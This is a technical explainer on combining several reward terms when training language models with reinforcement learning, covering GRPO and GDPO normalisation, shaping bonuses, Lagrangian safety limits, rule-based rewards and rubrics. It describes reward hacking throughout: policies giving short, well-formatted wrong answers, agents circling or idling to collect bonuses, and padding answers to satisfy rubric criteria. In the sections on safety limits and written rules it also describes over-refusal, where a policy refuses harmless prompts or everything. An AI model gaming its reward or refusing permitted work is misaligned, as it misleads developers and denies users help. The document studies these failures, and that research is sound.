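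They trained another 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and compared it with one trained on the plain sum, again using a language model as the judge. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons. With ties excluded, the transformed reward won 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Doubling the penalty without the logarithm won 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. The logarithm without the doubled penalty won only 7% on helpfulness, because the policy learned to deflect questions. The steeper penalty for failure therefore seems to matter more than the diminishing returns.

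Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the appendix includes an unintended control. With k = 1 and no logarithm, the formula only adds a constant to the score, which does not change the best policy. Yet adding 3 to every helpfulness score produced the same win rates as the main result, 75% and 52%, while adding 5 produced 47% and 57%. An effect as large as the reported one could therefore come from chance differences between runs or from the critic's early adjustment to the shifted rewards.

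### Adding terms before or after the transform

The effect of an added term depends on whether the code adds it before or after the transform. Fu's code subtracts a penalty for overlong answers from the raw score and then applies the sigmoid. A 2-point penalty lowers the reward from 0.73 to 0.27 for an answer that scores 1 point above the reference, but only from 0.998 to 0.982 for an answer that scores 6 points above it. If the reward model overrates long answers, the penalty barely lowers the reward for the ones it overrates most.

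Subtracting the penalty after the sigmoid lowers the total by the same amount whatever the answer's preference score, but the penalty's weight then has to suit a scale from 0 to 1. A penalty of 2 would outweigh any possible difference in preference score. Even a well-chosen weight has more relative influence as training goes on. Once most answers score above 0.95, a better answer can gain at most 0.05 from the reward model, while a format bonus of 0.1 still adds the full 0.1. Limiting the preference score can therefore shift reward hacking from the reward model to the added terms.

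## Adding several scores together

Some terms added to a reward can't change which policy is best. The simplest adds the same amount to every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out when training compares those answers.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless terms. They studied agents that act in many steps and receive extra rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), its potential, which might estimate how close the agent is to its goal. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a bonus of

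F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. According to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey, nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1. In that case, the bonuses over a whole episode add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last states is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The agent can't choose its starting state s₀, so if every episode also ends at the same potential, the total added reward is constant and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other change is safe in every environment.

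Klassen's (2016) slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show what can go wrong with other bonuses. A bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal. Each move loses 1 point and reaching the goal gains 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain points forever by going back and forth. With a potential that rises by 3 at each position, moving back also loses the 3 points gained by moving forward. A round trip then loses 2 points, and the best plan is to go straight to the goal.

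In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case in a boat-racing game, where the agent circled a small area to collect the same items repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

Potential-based bonuses can speed up learning because they reward progress before the episode ends. This works only if the training code credits individual steps. If it adds up the bonuses and gives each answer a single score, every answer to a prompt gets the same total bonus, so the bonuses have no effect.

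### How a tiny progress bonus caused collapse

Wang (2026) tested a bonus that resembles potential-based shaping in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and received 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step, the model also predicted what it would observe next. The bonus was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy since the previous step, so it could change an episode's total by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success. The shaping theorem doesn't apply because this potential depends on the policy's own predictions, but a bonus this small looks harmless.

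With standard GRPO, however, every ALFWorld run collapsed if it kept the bonus throughout training. The 4-billion-parameter model finished with a 1% success rate, compared with 49.5% without the bonus. Its predictions became perfectly accurate because it had learned to spend all 50 steps in situations that were easy to predict.

The collapse occurred because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a small term can have a large effect on the update when the main score is tied. In groups where every rollout failed, the bonus supplied most of the variation, so the division cancelled its coefficient. Lowering the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 therefore did not prevent the collapse. The code also normalised the rewards of individual steps, so the cancellation that keeps an episode's total small had no effect.

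Removing the division raised the success rate to 51.6%. A run with the same change and no bonus reached 52.6%, so the bonus contributed nothing. In another run, Wang kept the division and dropped the groups in which every rollout failed. This prevented collapse, but the success rate was only 39.6%.

### What a weight really controls

Most developers who combine several criteria use a fixed weighted sum, as Yang and colleagues note. Under GRPO, the advantage of rollout i is then

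A_i = [ w₁ × (f₁,i − mean of f₁) + w₂ × (f₂,i − mean of f₂) + … ] / standard deviation of R

where R is the total reward. The denominator is the same for every term, so a term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how much the term varies within the group. Suppose a reward for using software tools adds a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1, each with a weight of 1. If their standard deviations in a group are 2 and 0.5 and they are uncorrelated, the format score supplies only 6% of the variance in the total. In a group where all the answers are equally correct, it supplies all of it.

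Competing reward terms can also shrink the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out. Suppose two answers are correct but long, and each scores 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity. A third is wrong but short and scores 0 and 1. A fourth is wrong and slightly too long, and scores 0 and 0.98. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. GRPO gives the fourth answer an advantage of −1.73 and the other three 0.58 each, so the update reinforces the short wrong answer as strongly as the two correct ones.

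Influence also depends on how often a term varies at all. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, call the share of groups in which a term varies its density. If each answer satisfies a yes-or-no term with probability p, the density with G rollouts per group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With 16 rollouts per group, a term that half of all answers satisfy varies within practically every group. A term that 1% or 99% of answers satisfy varies within only 15% of groups.

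The policy learns to satisfy some terms sooner than others. Shortening answers is usually easier than solving harder problems, so a length score can rise quickly even with a low weight. The easier term can also be one a developer wouldn't expect. *SAW* describes a tool-calling run with equal weights in which correctness levelled off quickly while the format score was still changing.

### Normalising each score separately

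NVIDIA's GDPO, or group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, removes the differences in scale. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with groups of two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, even though the better answer in the second group satisfies both criteria instead of one.

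GDPO normalises each term within the group before adding them:

A_k,i = (f_k,i − mean of f_k) / standard deviation of f_k

A_i = w₁A₁,i + w₂A₂,i + …

It then normalises the sums across the whole batch, so that adding more terms doesn't make the updates larger. The table leaves out that step and uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts.

| Totals of the two rollouts | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
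|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1 and 1 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

GDPO can also give different advantages to answers with the same total score. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves that GRPO never does this within a group and that separate normalisation generally does. Suppose one of four answers is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and one is both wrong and badly formatted. GRPO gives the first three answers the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives the correct answer 0.63 and the two well-formatted ones 0.37, because fewer answers in this group are correct than are well formatted.

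This does not always work. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts, where two satisfy only the first criterion and the third satisfies only the second. They write that GDPO yields non-zero advantages here, where GRPO gives zeros. Each term's advantages are non-zero, but the two terms are exact opposites, so with equal weights they sum to zero for every rollout.

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, with the correctness and format scores described above. Across five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy on a public benchmark was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains for a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format.

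GRPO without the division by the standard deviation was nearly as accurate as ordinary GRPO, but none of its answers had the correct format. In Wang's experiment, the same change had kept training from failing. The results probably differ because the division amplifies small reward terms, which helps when the term is a format rule the policy has to learn but does harm when the policy can satisfy the term by no longer attempting the task.

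GDPO amplifies small terms too. Suppose one of 16 rollouts earns a bonus and the others don't. Its score is above the group's mean by 15/16 of the bonus, and the standard deviation is a quarter of the bonus, so it gets an advantage of 3.75 from this term and the others get −0.25. These advantages are the same whether the bonus is 0.01 or 100, so developers have to express a term's importance through w alone. The size of a difference within a term is lost, so an answer that scores 3.0 for correctness when the other 15 score 2.9 also gets 3.75.

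Wang tried this kind of separate normalisation with the prediction bonus. The policy did not collapse, but two runs finished with success rates of 27.9% and 32.1%, both lower than in the matching runs without the bonus.

### Correctness against length

Liu and colleagues also trained three reasoning models on competition maths problems for 500 steps. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 point for being at most 4,000 tokens long. With both algorithms, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to keep nearly all its answers within the limit after about 100 steps, and its accuracy dropped at first. Accuracy then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO. With GRPO, it began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest answers in each batch became longer.

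The table shows results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition. During this test, the models could write up to 32,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy before training | With GRPO | With GDPO | Over-long answers before training | With GRPO | With GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
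| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better than GRPO in every comparison, but all three models still lost accuracy. On the four other maths benchmarks, results for the two larger models were mixed. For example, with the 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO was slightly more accurate on two of the four. AIME has only 30 problems, so a three-point difference is about one problem, although sampling 16 answers to each problem makes the figures steadier.

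An obvious response to the lost accuracy is to reduce the weight on length. With the 7-billion-parameter model, reducing it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME answers by less than half a point under GRPO and by at most 1.3 points under GDPO. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. Under GRPO, the weight cancels in any group where only length varies, just as the coefficient did in Wang's experiment. This doesn't explain the GDPO result, because GDPO applies the weight after normalising each term. The reason there may be that a short wrong answer scores higher than a long wrong one at any positive weight, so on problems the policy gets wrong either way, it can shorten its answer without losing any reward for correctness.

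### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues also tried a gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers. Without the gate, a short wrong answer and a long correct one each get 1 point. With it, the short wrong answer gets 0, the long correct one still gets 1, and a short correct answer gets 2. Verma's search agent was an earlier example of what can happen without a gate, because its side terms added reward whether or not the answer was right.

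The results for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME were as follows.

| Training | Accuracy | Over-long answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, no gate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, no gate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Combining GDPO with the gate produced the highest accuracy but far more over-long answers than GDPO alone. The gain of 2.3 points over the untrained model is less than the gain from solving one more problem. The drop in the share of over-long answers from 85.6% to 12.3%, with no visible loss of accuracy, is the stronger result. On the other benchmarks, adding the gate to GDPO changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points.

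With the gate, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of over-long answers, whereas the effect was erratic without it. A developer can therefore use the gate to set which score takes priority and the weight to make finer adjustments.

On problems that the policy never solves, the gate removes all pressure to be brief, which may be why so many AIME answers stayed long. When correctness and length are normalised separately, the gated length term also reinforces correctness as well as brevity. If only one of 16 answers is correct and it is also short, it gets 3.75 from correctness and another 3.75 from length.

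Liu and colleagues then trained the same model on coding problems with a score for the share of tests passed and a length reward given only when the program passed them all. In some runs, they added a point for code that compiled and ran without errors, even if its results were wrong. With GDPO, this third term reduced the share of programs that failed to compile or had runtime errors on all four benchmarks, including from 13.2% to 2.5% on CodeContests. But the share of tests passed also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points.

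### Terms that rarely vary

Normalising each term separately puts the terms on the same scale but doesn't correct for how many groups each one varies in. In the example with 16 rollouts, the squared advantages add up to 3.75² + 15 × 0.25² = 15. Zheng and colleagues show that for any term, this sum is G − 1 in each group of G rollouts where the term varies and zero in the other groups. A term that varies in 10% of groups therefore contributes a ninth as much over the batch as one that varies in 90%.

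Their method, density-aware reward aggregation (DARA), multiplies each term's advantages by

w_k = √(highest density of any term / density of term k)

with a maximum of 5. In the example, the rarer term gets a weight of 3. One version applies the extra weight to all advantages and another only to positive ones, so that a correct but over-long answer doesn't receive a larger penalty.

They tested both versions on tool calling and on the same kind of maths reward as Liu and colleagues, with a 4,000-token limit. With the 7-billion-parameter model, 99% of training answers were within the limit after about 50 steps, while GDPO took 142 steps. After 50 steps, the version that strengthens all advantages left 1.1% of benchmark answers over-long, compared with 6.8% for GDPO, but it was less accurate (56.0% compared with 57.5%). Strengthening only positive advantages gave 58.3% accuracy and 3.7% over-long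 answers.

These results point to a weakness of the formula. A term counts as rare, with the same density, whether almost no answer satisfies it or almost every answer does. In the maths runs, the length term became rare because nearly all of the policy's answers satisfied it. DARA then put more weight on the few remaining violations, although accuracy had more room to improve.

Density correction was more clearly useful when the tool-calling task had a third reward, for keeping the reasoning to 16 words or fewer. With GDPO, adding this reward reduced average format compliance from 97.1% to 94.4%. With DARA's symmetric version, compliance barely changed, from 97.6% to 97.4%.

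The same experiments are an independent check on GDPO. GDPO again did better than GRPO on tool calling, where it raised the small model's format compliance from 81.0% to 97.1%. On maths, it was 0.8 to 1.4 points less accurate than GRPO for all three models after 50 steps, though it produced fewer over-long answers. Liu and colleagues trained for ten times as long, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict.

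### When the total rises and accuracy falls

A weighted sum can lead to reward hacking even if every scorer works correctly. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with three equally weighted rewards, each between 0 and 1, for the answer's accuracy, format and length. The length reward stayed at its maximum for answers of up to 2,800 tokens, then fell to 0 at the hard limit of 3,000.

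Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the policy switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers. The average total score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 even though accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the format and length scores together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

A short, well-formatted wrong answer earns 2 points. A long attempt that reaches the right result but runs out of space before closing its formatting tags earns about 1. A short, well-formatted correct answer would earn 3, but the policy first has to produce one. As short wrong answers become more common, more groups contain no correct answer and so provide no signal for accuracy, which makes it hard for the policy to recover.

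The same thing happened when models had to answer questions from retrieved documents. One reward measured correctness and another measured how well the citations supported the text. In one example, the answer was Rob Davies, a name that appeared in the documents. The model cited the relevant document and wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry, but never gave the name.

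The equal-weight sum only partly explains the drop in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues repeated the maths experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct using other algorithms. Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 55.9% before training and 37.5% after training with GRPO. With the same rewards and weights, it was 52.5% with GDPO and 54.3% with PPO. The way GRPO normalises the total probably made the drop larger. PPO may also have optimised the easy terms less strongly, since its format score reached only 53.5%, compared with 94.4% for GRPO.

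### Weights that change during training

To prevent this, Yuan and colleagues recalculate the weights as training goes on. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, tracks three quantities for each term: its running average μ_i, its standard deviation σ_i and the latest change in its average, Δ_i. From these it computes

shortfall: S_i = softplus( k_s × (μ_all − μ_i) )

volatility: V_i = 1 + λ × σ_i / μ_i

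progress: P_i = softplus( −k_p × Δ_i )

w_i = K × S_i V_i P_i / (sum of S_j V_j P_j over all terms)

Here μ_all is the mean of the terms' averages, K is the number of terms, and k_s, k_p and λ are settings. The function softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) turns any number into a positive one. A term gains weight if it lags behind the others, varies a lot relative to its average, or has stopped improving.

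Suppose the running averages match the scores at step 40, with accuracy at 0.09 and the other two terms at about 0.94, and none of them is changing. With the default settings for maths, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.87 and the other two terms get 0.06 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer then gets a reward of 0.13, while a correct answer that fails the other two tests gets 2.87.

The table shows averages over the three maths benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the mean of the three criteria.

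| Model and weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, before training | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 | 32.3 |
| Equal weights | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 70.5 |
| Adaptive weights | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 71.0 |

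For the Qwen model, adaptive weights restored the lost accuracy and added almost 5 points. However, format and length scored about 25 points lower than with equal weights, and the mean of the three criteria was also lower. Another rule, which gives more weight to terms that are improving quickly, had the best mean, 80.7, with an accuracy of 51.2. For DeepSeek-Math, adaptive weights improved accuracy with almost no loss on the other terms.

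Adaptive weights produced an overall gain of only about half a point when one reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence in open-ended answers. These scores tend to rise together, so the policy had little chance to raise one by lowering another.

The size of the gains is uncertain because the main results come from single runs. Changing one setting at a time gave accuracies between 54.5% and 60.7% for the Qwen model, and the default settings gave the highest result. The lowest accuracy was well above the 37.5% from equal weights but slightly below the accuracy before training.

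Adaptive weights and DARA can change the same weight in opposite directions. For example, once nearly every answer satisfies the length limit, DARA raises the weight on length, while the adaptive rule lowers it. The adaptive rule is the better choice if accuracy matters most and lags behind, but it doesn't account for which criterion is more important, so it would move weight to format if format lagged behind.

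Developers can supply that information as a starting preference. Yuan and colleagues tried weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other terms. Accuracy was only 45.9% when these weights were fixed, perhaps because a short, well-formatted wrong answer then earns as much as a correct answer that is long and badly formatted. When the adaptive rule used the weights as a lasting preference, accuracy was 60.2%, about the same as with the adaptive rule alone. The team did not test a gate, which would have removed the reward for short wrong answers.

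Summing log-sigmoids also makes it harder for a high score on one criterion to offset a low score on another. Alternatively, developers can set a limit for one criterion, such as the average harmfulness of answers, and have training adjust that criterion's weight until the policy meets the limit.

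## Safety limits, written rules and rubrics as reward terms

The simplest way to keep helpfulness from making up for harm is to switch between two reward models.

### Switching between two scores

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict, which may confuse a single model. Both models give scores between 0 and 1, and *Llama 2* (2023) combines them with this rule:

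R = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15

R = helpfulness score, otherwise

The training code turns the result back into an unbounded score with the logit function, log(R / (1 − R)). It then standardises that score and subtracts a KL penalty.

On a prompt with a safety tag, the helpfulness score doesn't count, so it can't offset harm. On other prompts, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14.

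The threshold misses many unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of answers scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low. On an untagged prompt, the other 45% would be rewarded for helpfulness alone.

The rule can reward the policy for making an unhelpful answer less safe. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt scores 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.20 for safety. Its reward is the helpfulness score, 0.05. If its safety score drops to 0.14, the reward becomes the safety score and rises to 0.14.

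### A limit on average harm

Developers can limit the average harm instead of switching between scores. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They also ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

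The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. A limit needs a meaningful zero, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not provide, so the team added a second term to the cost model's loss:

−log sigmoid(s × C(y))

Here C(y) is the cost of answer y, and s is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The term pushes the cost above 0 for harmful answers and below 0 for safe ones.

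Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem with an adjustable weight λ:

min over the policy, max over λ ≥ 0, of [ −J_R + λ × J_C ]

J_R is the average reward, and J_C is the average cost minus the limit. At any given moment the policy trains on an ordinary weighted sum, R − λC. After each policy update, the code changes the weight:

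log λ_new = log λ_old + α × λ_old × J_C

The setting α controls how fast the weight changes. The table uses the settings from the team's third training round (a limit of −3, a starting weight of 1 and α = 0.04), but the costs are invented.

| Update | Average cost | Cost above the limit (J_C) | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1.35 | 1.51 |

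The weight on harm, λ, rises as long as the policy exceeds the limit. If the average cost then falls to −4, which is within the limit, a fourth update lowers λ to 1.42. The code also divides the policy's update by 1 + λ, so a higher λ shifts influence from reward to cost without making the update larger. Cost has 50% of the total weight when λ is 1 and 60% when λ is 1.51.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. They also rated the final model more helpful. But every round used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so the limit doesn't explain the whole improvement.

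Comparing the limit with fixed weights tests it more directly. The team trained on R − νC with seven fixed values of ν from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 compared the resulting models with the original. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but improved the model less than the adjustable weight did.

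In theory, for a given KL penalty, some fixed weight leads to the same best policy as the limit. In practice, a limit helps because training finds the weight and can change it as the policy becomes safer. The team tried no fixed weights between 2 and 5, so a well-chosen one might have done as well as the limit.

### What a limit on the average leaves open

A limit on average cost allows some very harmful answers. If nine answers have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −3.5, which satisfies a limit of −3. Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit for every possible answer, but relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the strict version.

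The trained policy may also fail to meet the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee, and replaces the limit on average cost with a probabilistic guarantee. Another successor, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

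All of these limits apply to the cost model's scores, so they depend on its accuracy. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model was wrong about whether an answer was safe or harmful for about 14% of test answers. A policy could therefore meet the limit partly by producing harmful answers that the cost model scores as less harmful than they are.

Setting an impossible limit can make training fail. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) showed this with a game agent that was required never to touch the ground. The weight on that constraint kept growing until the critic's loss diverged and performance collapsed. In another experiment, an agent learned to satisfy several achievable constraints at once but stopped attempting its main task. Adding success at the main task as a further constraint solved this problem. A chatbot could similarly meet a strict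 limit on harm by refusing every request.

### Keeping each score in its useful range

Limits can also reduce over-optimisation. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward measured word overlap between the model's reply and the real one, and the other measured whether both had the same intent, such as asking a question. The team judged quality by averaging other automatic metrics.

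When the policy trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. The team calls the reward value at which quality peaked the proxy point. Because the rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points, so the team fitted a surface to results from several runs and used its highest point.

The paper's best method minimizes the policy's distance from the reference model, which is usually a penalty term, while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. Each reward has its own adjustable weight between −1 and 1. If a reward overshoots its proxy point, its weight can become negative, so further increases lower the total.

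This method produced higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though each method was allowed ten preliminary tuning runs. It was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results. A version that maximised both rewards but constrained them not to exceed their proxy points did worse, probably because its training was less stable.

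However, developers need a trustworthy measure of quality to find the proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a search that adjusts the targets during a single training run. This uses less compute but still requires that measure. They tested a small model with two rewards and used no human ratings, so it is unclear how well the method works for a modern chatbot.

### Written rules with fitted weights

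A learned safety score can reward behaviour that nobody intended. When OpenAI asked people to rank answers about self-harm, some favoured answers that gave a US hotline number, which would not help users outside the US. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) instead put detailed instructions directly into the reward.

OpenAI's written policy assigns one of three responses to each kind of request. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal is more tailored, such as an empathetic reply to someone asking for methods of self-harm. The model should comply with all other requests, including harmless ones that look dangerous.

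The team broke these instructions down into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it criticises the user, or that it complies with the request. For each proposition, a grader model estimates the probability that the statement is true. The code also combines these probabilities to estimate how likely the answer is to be ideal, less good or unacceptable. Each of these numbers becomes a feature φ, and the reward is

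R = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

where r is the preference score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the response the policy calls for.

To find the weights, the team had a model write four answers of known rank to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. The fitting procedure then minimises this loss over pairs of answers:

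max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

The loss is zero when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Suppose the preference scores are 1 for a perfect refusal and 3 for a harmful answer. Without rules, the loss is 3. If the fitted weights add 2 points for refusing and subtract 1.5 for complying, the totals become 3 and 1.5, and the loss is 0.

Because the loss includes the preference score, the weights automatically suit that reward model's scale. Fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the team used to tune the grader's prompts.

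The table compares three versions of a model roughly the size of GPT-4. Human evaluators produced the first two columns of results. The last column shows the grader's verdicts on answers to 790 risky prompts from real users.

| Training reward | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals | Unsafe answers to risky prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| With human safety comparisons | 0% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
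| With written rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The rules prevented most unsafe answers while causing few needless refusals. Human comparisons prevented more, so they could still be the better choice where one harmful answer does far more damage than a needless refusal. They also made the policy overly cautious, partly because of gaps in the data. In an early run, the policy refused every harmless test prompt because the comparisons contained too few examples of bad refusals. The team had to correct the data before producing the results above.

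The rules also depend on a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests.

Another possible weakness is that the total effect of the rules is capped, because every feature lies between 0 and 1, while the preference score has no cap. The team fitted the weights before reinforcement learning began, so if the policy later found harmful answers, their preference scores could be high enough to outweigh the rules.

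Developers can also add a safety score when training on existing comparisons without generating new answers. *Hybrid Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) combined such training with a reward that weighted a toxicity classifier at 0.95 and a reading-level score at 0.05.

### Which safety rules deserve more weight

When a reward model scores several safety rules, some scores are more reliable than others. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten rules, such as avoiding discrimination. Rules with more evenly spread ratings were worse at predicting which answer people preferred. The correlation between accuracy and entropy, which measures this spread, was −0.93.

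The method therefore gives rule k the weight

w_k = e^(−H_k/τ) / (sum of e^(−H_j/τ) over all rules)

where H_k is the entropy of the rule's ratings and τ is 2 by default. If there are two rules with entropies of 0.5 and 2.5, they get weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

On the safety part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, these weights gave 88.5% accuracy, against 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a network that learned the weights. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five test sets, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Li and colleagues did not train a policy on the scores, so they did not test whether the weights reduce reward hacking.

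Low entropy is also an unreliable sign of a useful rule. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has an entropy of zero and gets the highest weight, although it can't tell any two answers apart. Mu's method avoids this problem because it chooses weights by how well the total reward ranks known answers.

### Rubrics for tasks without a verifier

No program can fully verify medical advice or an essay, so since 2025 developers have increasingly trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a separate rubric for each prompt. In one version, the reward is a weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In another, the judge considers the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

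A weighted sum creates the same problem here as it does for helpfulness and harm. Suppose the essential criterion for a question about chest pain is to recommend emergency care. An answer that omits this advice but satisfies one important and two optional criteria scores 1.3, while an answer that satisfies only the essential criterion scores 1.0.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds that training on weighted sums of rubric criteria can raise rubric scores while making answers less appropriate. To test whether the summing causes this, it keeps the wording of the criteria but groups them into units that count only if the answer meets every criterion in the unit. For example, recommending a drug might add nothing to the score unless the answer also asks about allergies. Grouping recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, and having the judge score the list as a whole recovered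 nearly 40%. Most of the loss remained in both cases, so the weighted sum can't be the only cause.

Rubric criteria can also encourage reward hacking, because most of them reward an answer for including something, and a policy can satisfy many of these by adding material. In the custom rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied, 90.2% of criteria rewarded including something and only 8.6% required leaving something out. The reward-hacking patterns the paper found were weaker on HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which 22.5% of criteria concern things to leave out.

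HealthBench subtracts points when an answer does something undesirable, whereas the paper's alternative adds points when it doesn't. Suppose a rubric has 10 points for good content and 5 for avoiding bad content. An empty answer gets 0 out of 10 under the first system and 5 out of 15 under the second. The second system's scores look better, but both systems rank the answers to a given prompt in the same order, and GRPO would compute the same advantages from both.

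### Combining preferences, checklists and a veto

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) combined rubric rewards with a reward model trained on about 5 million human votes. When they trained FLUX.2-dev, an open image model, on the reward model's score alone, the score kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined.

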